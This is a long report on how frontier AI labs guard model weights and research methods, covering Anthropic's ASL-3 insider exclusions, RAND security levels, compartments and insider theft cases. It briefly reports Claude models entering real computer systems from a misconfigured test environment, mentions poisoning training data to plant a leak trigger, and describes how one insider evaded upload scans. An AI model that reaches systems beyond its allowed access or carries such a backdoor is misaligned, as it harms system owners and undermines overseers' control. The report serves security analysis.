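An incident in 2026 shows how a supplier can undo a lab's own precautions, although no weights were stolen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which closed it within a day.

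The other incident involved a test environment run by an outside company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems to a misconfiguration in that environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. Isolation is among the strongest protections on RAND's list, but one wrong setting removed it here.

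### What the labs promise

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with familiar techniques. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

Anthropic based the exclusion on the kind of model ASL-3 was designed for, one that might help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. It reasoned that a state capable of such a sophisticated theft would gain little from a model of that kind, and said further testing should confirm this. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is good at breaking into computers or cracking codes, because even the most capable state would want one.

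Anthropic has weakened its commitment to security beyond ASL-3. In March 2025 it specified capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but only recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry. The recommendation applies once models can replace scarce weapons experts, or can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because if one careful developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

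Anthropic does promise unilaterally to research defences against the best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April 2026 that these projects had started. They are part of its public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. There is no firmer penalty for missing the goals than the company's acceptance that doing so would "reflect poorly" on it, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds instead. A model with "High" capability needs a matching set of security controls, and OpenAI says it will halt development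 of a "Critical" one until it has worked out what controls would be enough. The framework describes the controls by type, such as access management and auditing, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers they are meant to stop. OpenAI's reply to the *Financial Times* in December 2026, as reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), was equally general.

DeepMind is the easiest company to hold to its wording, because RAND has published what each security level involves. DeepMind's standard is lower than Anthropic's in one respect, because SL2 does not cover organised criminal groups with a million dollars to spend, which ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

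### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes some insiders from the threats it is meant to stop. Before May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones controlled by a state. On 14 May, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

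Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It does cover "basic" insiders, who have neither. The standard therefore applies to a salesperson who tries to steal the model, but not to an engineer who works on it every day. RAND's SL3 does cover such engineers, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

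The controls still apply to the excluded staff. An engineer who wants the weights needs a colleague's approval, and Anthropic says it is working on stronger protection against insiders for its higher levels. But the company no longer claims these controls are good enough to stop such a person. That may well be realistic, though Anthropic lowered the claim just before it would have had to meet it.

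Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to other firms, some of which build competing models. In an online discussion, one critic argued that senior people at those firms could probably get the weights if they wanted to, and that Anthropic was therefore breaking its own policy. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied briefly that the May revision dealt with the concern. The critic found this odd, since it seemed to class hundreds of people outside the company, some with a motive to take the weights, as "sophisticated insiders", whom the standard does not cover.

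Another participant read the policy as covering data-centre staff under its rules for outside partners, not its rules for insiders. Anthropic's 2025 account partly supports this reading, because the company requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. But a partner's controls are least reliable against the people who run the partner, and Anthropic's brief reply did not explain why the company was comfortable with that.

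The same month, the Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized a separate change. In 2023 the company had promised to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and it hadn't fully done so. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that commitment, and denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying that changes need its board's approval. But the board is part of the company, and no outside body can stop a lab from narrowing a voluntary standard.

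### Anthropic's restricted clusters

In November 2026, according to Mathur, Anthropic announced that it had set up highly restricted clusters of linked computers for training and running its most sensitive frontier models. The clusters are meant to make both the weights and the underlying techniques harder to steal. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments.

A restricted cluster reduces the number of machines that hold the file and the number of people who can reach them. It also makes a tight limit on outgoing data more practical, because a network with one narrow purpose has little ordinary traffic to hide a theft. Much of the benefit depends on how often the weights have to leave the cluster. A model that the company wants to sell widely must eventually run in many places, and a thief would target a copy in a less protected data centre.

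After finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. RAND calls for this degree of control over software only at SL5. Using its own software protects the lab from malicious updates to popular libraries, but fewer outsiders examine that software, so its bugs may last longer.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, partly because of this work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

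Outsiders have little means of checking any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, which listed the cost of such measures as a risk to investors. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. There is no similar reassurance about the clusters themselves, because their value depends on details that a lab has good reason not to publish, such as who can enter and how much data can leave.

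## Protecting methods that people carry in their heads

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights because the file is so large, but it doesn't stop a researcher from explaining a method in conversation. To protect its algorithmic insights, a lab has to control who learns them, which hinders research much more than guarding a file does.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insight" to cover both the idea behind a better technique and the practical knowledge of how to make it work. One of their examples is the Chinchilla result. With a fixed amount of computing power, a lab can train a large model on less data or a smaller model on more, and the result showed that labs had often been making their models too big and training them on too little data. A person can state this lesson in one sentence, but someone who stole the weights of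 a model trained this way could see only how large the model was, not how much data had gone into it.

Another example is speculative decoding, which makes a finished model answer faster. A small model drafts the next few words, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes about as long as producing a single word. The system keeps the words that pass and discards the rest. This leaves no trace in the large model's weights, so someone who stole only those weights wouldn't learn the method from them.

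An insight rarely exists only in code, so locking away the code protects only one copy. Published methods don't count as insights, although a lab's unusually good implementation of one can. Researchers have published both examples above, so neither is secret now. RAND's notes on the expert discussions also cover knowledge of what doesn't work, which can save a rival from repeating failed experiments.

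Some insights are easier to hide than others. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors know this is possible and can try to do the same, but a small change to the training process may be invisible from outside. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

### What an insight is worth

RAND doesn't estimate the value of individual insights, but it cites a rate of progress at which the computing needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a method that halves the computing needed is worth roughly eight months of average progress.

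For other savings, the value in months is 8 × log₂(1/r), where r is the share of the original computing power that the lab still needs. A method that saves 10 percent has an r of 0.9 and is worth about 1.2 months. Ten separate 10 percent savings would be worth about a year if they could all be combined, so a lab can lose a lot through small leaks.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because eight months is an average for 2012 to 2023 and a lab today may be improving its methods faster or more slowly. Savings measured in a small experiment may also shrink in a full-size training run. And savings can overlap, so two methods that each save 10 percent may together save less than the calculated 19 percent.

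The formula also counts only the cost of reaching a level of performance that someone has already reached. It can't be used to value an insight that lets models do something new, because the old methods might not have got there with any affordable amount of extra computing. For such an insight, an estimate of 1.2 or even eight months could be far too low.

The formula often overstates a method's value to a thief. If the thief's own researchers would have found the method in two months, stealing it saves at most two months, however much computing the method saves. The thief also has to get the method working on different chips and with different data.

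### Forty-four ways in

RAND consulted twenty experts for its study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who sent in answers separately. They rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, and how well defences would stop it. The researchers compared the two kinds of rating to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

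Most of the participants came from security. Four were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialised in spying through people, but only one was an AI researcher. They were probably better at judging how thieves work than how much a restriction would slow a research team. The ratings were also crude, because RAND combined the experts' yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. RAND says the full scores are in an appendix, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

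The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, 38 of them from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Five of the six new ones exist because people can see, hear and remember an insight: former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets in response to a particular trigger.

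Spies use friendly conversation to draw out information, a method they call elicitation. The spy steers the discussion towards the subject and lets the other person fill in the details. AI researchers are good targets because many come from universities, where people talk openly about their work, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

Older kinds of surveillance also become more useful, because one recorded conversation may be enough to steal an algorithmic insight. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, including a bag of crisps, that vibrated as someone spoke.

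The participants rated human routes, and others that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Even an amateur with $1,000 might exploit a talkative former employee, trick someone into revealing a password or find a misconfigured system. These attacks need little skill because the defender has made a mistake.

This finding can't apply equally to every way of stealing through people. In RAND's 2024 scores for theft of model weights, planting a spy as a job candidate was nearly out of reach for anyone but a state, and it is no easier when the target is insights. The finding still makes sense overall, because an amateur who hears a secret has already stolen it, while one who gets a single password is still far from obtaining the weights.

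### Five levels for insights

RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) follow the same pattern as its levels for weights. To meet a given ISL, a lab must also protect its weights at the matching level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

| Level | Main additions for protecting insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Very little beyond SL1, such as software that detects intruders on important devices |
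| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices or removable drives; screening of new staff and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; approval for foreign travel; remote work only from approved fixed offices |
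| ISL5 | Isolated, shielded buildings; government-cleared staff, with those in the top compartments confined to one; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

RAND thinks that many labs may already meet the first two levels and could start on ISL3 now, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would change working life at AI labs. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and the company would review their papers and give them rules for social media. Some would have to take holidays so that a colleague could do their job and perhaps notice something wrong.

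The levels rest on expert judgement, not tests in a working lab. The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, on the threat from insiders and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Since states rarely reveal how they spy, people without an intelligence background may have seen less evidence.

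The other argument was about productivity. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether any particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption, which depends on how much the lab would lose if those secrets leaked.

### Working in compartments

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person and system holds only the part it needs. RAND gives the example of an imaginary lab whose training team has found a training recipe that greatly reduces the computing needed. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of training data.

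Without compartments, Chen asks a colleague on Slack, and the colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. Chen saves a copy on a laptop. A hacker who takes over any one of those people's accounts can get the recipe.

At ISL2, Chen's manager contacts the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. Only custom and good judgement stop the team head from sharing the rest of the recipe. At ISL3, a researcher cleared for the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The monitoring system flags the transfer because the two compartments have never exchanged material before.

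At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark so the lab can trace a leak to it. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to Chen's building on a drive.

With strict compartments, a hacker who controlled every computer on the data team would learn almost nothing about the recipe. But Chen would wait much longer for an answer, and it would cover only the question asked. Someone who could see both the recipe and the data might notice a better way of combining them. RAND acknowledges that confining people to one compartment is especially difficult in AI, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

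SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had put projects, including its first reasoning model, o1, into "tents" open only to approved staff. According to The Decoder, only staff with clearance could discuss o1 with the team building it. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", although OpenAI later gave more people access to just the parts they needed. SiliconANGLE also reported that tenting had slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, but did not estimate by how much.

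### OpenAI's shared code and chat

Outside the tents, OpenAI seems to have been much more open. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation based on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone who could read the code could therefore see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

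A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work and fix problems anywhere in the code. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may also have deterred some intruders, but that protection is disappearing because an AI agent can search the code far faster than a person can. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, according to the firm, reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

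OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the five sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. These statements don't directly contradict the complaints. A company can guard its newest model closely while leaving hundreds of smaller methods open to everyone who works there, and those methods are valuable when taken together.

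An intrusion in 2023 had already shown that a lab's internal discussions could expose technical details. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, according to unnamed sources who spoke to *The New York Times*. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. They didn't tell the police either, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

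Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That makes theft of the weights unlikely, since they aren't kept on Slack. But it also suggests that staff were discussing OpenAI's most important model where every employee, and anyone with an employee's account, could learn about its methods.

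Intruders have targeted internal chat at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic's Slack channels, including some where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as including business contacts and basic account records. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither company has published enough to resolve the difference.

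One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026 to improve the security of its infrastructure. Two months later, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After OpenAI was hacked that year, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns*. Aschenbrenner said the dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI said it was unrelated to the security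 concerns.

Aschenbrenner made the argument public in 2024 in Situational Awareness, a long essay about the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" argues that methods need protection sooner than weights do. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, but labs were already working out the methods for much stronger systems, and a thief could use those methods for years.

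Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing these methods would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. By comparison, he thought American restrictions on chip exports perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs. He also argued that labs could keep such secrets if they tried, since only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

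At the eight-month rate, a tenfold saving in computing is worth about 27 months of progress, so the estimate implies that American methods would be more than two years ahead if they didn't leak. The actual gap with Chinese models is only about seven months. IFP's estimates account for that gap with chips and distillation alone, so its size isn't evidence of a leak. Aschenbrenner might still answer that the secrets did leak, as the essay predicted they would within two years, and that remains possible.

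Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that tight security would slow American labs down. He argued that it is better to advance at 90 percent of full speed and keep the lead than to advance at full speed and lose all of it to theft. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so it has little reason to go first. The argument is strong if security works well and slows a lab by only 10 percent, but weaker if a lab has to adopt something like ISL5, which would probably slow it far more, or if rivals can learn most of what they need legally.

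### Why labs publish less

For years, labs published the kind of knowledge that Aschenbrenner wanted them to keep secret. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's sister lab DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. According to *Situational Awareness*, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances by 2024.

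DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reposts part of a *Financial Times* report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one said it was impossible to imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now. According to joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind said that telling researchers early what they could publish avoided wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

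Broader figures are harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that leading developers' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed some of the least about training data and computing. But the 2025 edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022, and suggested that companies were cutting costs and turning to faster ways of releasing their work.

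The rest of the field, meanwhile, has become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among those that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. Secrecy has therefore grown mainly at the few companies with the most valuable methods.

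Commercial competition seems to have mattered more than espionage in that change. The reports about DeepMind describe a company trying to stop competitors from benefiting from its research while investors worried that it had lost its lead to OpenAI. Holding back a paper works well against competitors who obey the law, but it does little against a spy who can read the company's chat if the lab shares everything internally. Stricter security would still push labs to publish less, since ISL4 includes a review of papers before publication.

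Secrecy may also encourage the people who know the methods to leave. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki on the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind over the previous 12 months. Of these, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that the losses coincided with the tighter publication rules, which may have made the lab less attractive to people who want credit for their discoveries. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the departures. But a six-month embargo on a paper protects little if one of its authors joins a competitor before it ends.

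## Insiders

Insiders are people with legitimate access who take or leak information by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. Labs have more to fear from them than from researchers who legally move to a rival, such as from DeepMind to Anthropic, and take a good deal of know-how with them. A recruited agent secretly works for a foreign government or a competitor, usually for money. A departing employee copies files to use in the next job. A coerced employee gives in to a state that can harm them or their family. A careless employee means no harm but talks too freely or lends a colleague a badge. Court records contain plenty about recruited agents and departing employees, but almost nothing about coerced or careless ones.

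### A recruited agent at Twitter

The clearest Silicon Valley example of recruitment comes from Twitter, not an AI lab. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence, quoted in Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022), a Saudi official met Abouammo in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later advertised online as worth $42,000. Abouammo then began looking up private details of Twitter accounts, including that of an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. The official paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and another $100,000 after Abouammo had left Twitter. In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes.

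Abouammo's bribes totalled about $240,000, less than a quarter of the budget RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate (OC3). He used his own access as an employee, so Twitter's defences against hackers made no difference. Bribing an employee is easier than planting a spy as a job candidate, because the employee has already passed the company's checks. Twitter required Abouammo to report gifts from business contacts. Such a rule gives a company grounds for dismissal, but someone taking bribes will ignore it.

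### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, which gave him authorised access to the material he later copied. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sets out the prosecution's case. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August.

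Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive account. He started on 21 May 2022 with 129 files and continued into the next spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, by the government's count, he took 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages.

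The trade secrets covered Google's infrastructure for training models, not the models themselves. They described its AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. At 100 kilobytes a page, the files would total 1.4 gigabytes. If outbound data were limited to 1 megabyte a second, a one-terabyte weights file would take 11.6 days to copy out, but the files Ding took would take only 23 minutes.

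Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. Ding later left Rongshu to found his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. One Zhisuan document described experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

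Google had many of the controls that security experts recommend. It logged file transfers, scanned uploads for confidential material, and had an alarm for employees whose badge and laptop appeared in different places. According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, Ding got past the scans by pasting text into Notes, which removed the authors' names and folder locations that the software looked for. He also gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding was in China, and Google didn't notice the mismatch with his laptop's location.

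The volume of data was another problem. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If it had wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, investigators would have had 600 false alarms to check every day.

Google caught one upload, of 66 files, in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google then searched its old logs and found the other uploads, 19 months after the thefts began. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his house the day before.

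It is uncertain how much the files would have helped a competitor. The defence argued that they were personal notes, and its expert witness found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone. One Chinese company that considered hiring him had worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its systems were so specialised. But an expert hired by the defence had reason to play down the files' value, and Ding told investors he could copy Google's platform.

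A conviction for economic espionage in America requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. That government need not have ordered the theft or even known about it, as Judge Vince Chhabria ruled when Ding tried to have the charges dismissed. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and listed state-owned companies as prospective customers, but he did so in late 2023, months after the uploads on which the charges relied. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as concluding that, by then, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

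On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities that it linked to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

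### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, faces one charge of illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted.

According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026 in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the evidence that prosecutors say points to Alfozan. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse had asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt its memory card. On 5 October a camera filmed Alfozan apparently looking behind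 the television, and the same day security staff found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag. He had also asked an internal AI tool which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that The Indian Express describes.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project there, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and child's flights out of the country after the arrest. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. A defence lawyer argued that Alfozan had reason to stay because he had a US citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Another of his lawyers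 denied any foreign involvement. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October.

The case for espionage then weakened. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, remarking that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The ruling concerned only bail. At the same hearing, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the US Attorney's Office also objected that the defence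 was treating an unfinished investigation as complete.

The two statements from prosecutors are compatible. An engineer's computer can hold an employer's secrets for ordinary reasons, so finding them there doesn't prove theft. The number of recordings is also hard to interpret. A voice-activated recorder can split one meeting into many files, but if the recordings cover many separate meetings, someone was probably bugging OpenAI for longer than two days. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

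OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That assurance does not cover what people discussed in the room. Prosecutors have left Alfozan's motive open, arguing in October that the recording was a crime whether he hoped to advance his own business, help a foreign government, or both.

### Pressure and carelessness

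Prosecutors did not describe a state forcing the employee to spy in either case. Ding wanted a better career, and had sent his CV to a Chinese recruiter a year before his first upload. In messages that prosecutors quoted, the Saudi royal appealed to Alfozan's loyalty and ambition. Axios's 2024 list of threats to AI developers included staff pressured into spying by authoritarian home countries, but named no example.

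The lack of known cases is weak evidence that coercion is rare. Someone whose parents the police have threatened has a strong reason to keep quiet, and most of the proof would be in the country that made the threat. A lab can make it easier to come forward by promising that staff who report an approach early will keep their jobs. This promise is easy to make, but it only works if employees believe it.

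Carelessness also seldom reaches a court, because it usually isn't a crime. The best-documented example comes from the Ding trial. An intern had swiped Ding's badge for him, which helped to hide the theft of Google's chip designs. The intern testified that Ding hadn't said he was raising money in China, and that colleagues often swiped for each other after Google told staff to return to the office.

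Other evidence comes from anonymous sources. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at several leading labs and told The Washington Times in 2024 that researchers were taking their laptops to Starbucks to work. It didn't name the labs, to protect its sources. More recently, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees often altered the company's internal testing tools, and that the changes were not always checked for security flaws. OpenAI says it now reviews those tools regularly. There is no comparable public case of an AI researcher giving away a secret in conversation, which is unsurprising because casual conversations rarely leave a record.

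### The cases that never reach court

Known cases overrepresent reckless insiders, because prosecutors can only charge people who are caught. Ding was unusually easy to catch once anyone looked. He pitched his company on a stage in Beijing, and the next day his investor published a biography that mentioned his work at Google. An engineer who took the same files, joined a Chinese company quietly and never mentioned Google would probably have escaped notice. A lab that designs its defences around the known cases may therefore miss more careful thieves.

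It is unclear how common theft is. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI said in 2024 that China's rivals in the United States were having their technology stolen "on a routine basis", but he offered no public evidence that outsiders could check. Harris had also heard of a lab security official who saw no reason to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. But an intelligence service that stole a model would have no reason to publish it, and a company that stole a training method could use it in a model that looked quite different.

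Charges can also overstate espionage. Officials spoke of national security when they announced both cases, but the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions, and prosecutors have conceded that they have no evidence of spying by Alfozan. Counting espionage cases from press releases therefore overstates their number, though counting only convictions misses undetected spying.

### Hiring people without their files

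In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell its software team about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding, who still worked at Google, replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job. He was partly right. Employees may take their general skill and experience to a competitor, and California, where most of the American labs are based, won't enforce contracts that forbid this. But a specific trade secret stays protected even when someone has memorised it. Although a former employer can search its logs for copied files, it can rarely prove whether a researcher remembered an idea or the new team worked it out independently.

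The difference mattered in two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin soon temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that Li no longer held its files. She issued the order as an emergency measure, without finding that Li had stolen anything.

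The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because it described what former xAI employees had done but identified no misconduct by OpenAI. A dismissal at that stage means only that the accusations, even if true, wouldn't amount to a valid claim against OpenAI.

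A lab that suspects theft therefore has a much better chance against the person who copied the files than against the new employer, unless it can show that the employer asked for the files or used them. The hiring lab still has good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing with them, because one stolen file on its systems could be the evidence a competitor needs.

### Logs, background checks and their costs

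Companies can log what staff do, check their backgrounds, and restrict their travel and devices. Google did all of these to some degree, and the Ding case shows where each fell short.

Logs were very useful for reconstructing the theft but did little to stop it. Google could probably have caught Ding sooner by combining records it already had, since he spent five months in China in 2022 and 2023 while on its payroll. It could also have searched public sources for employees' names, which would have revealed his start-up within weeks of the Beijing pitch, though many employees would resent having their activities outside work monitored.

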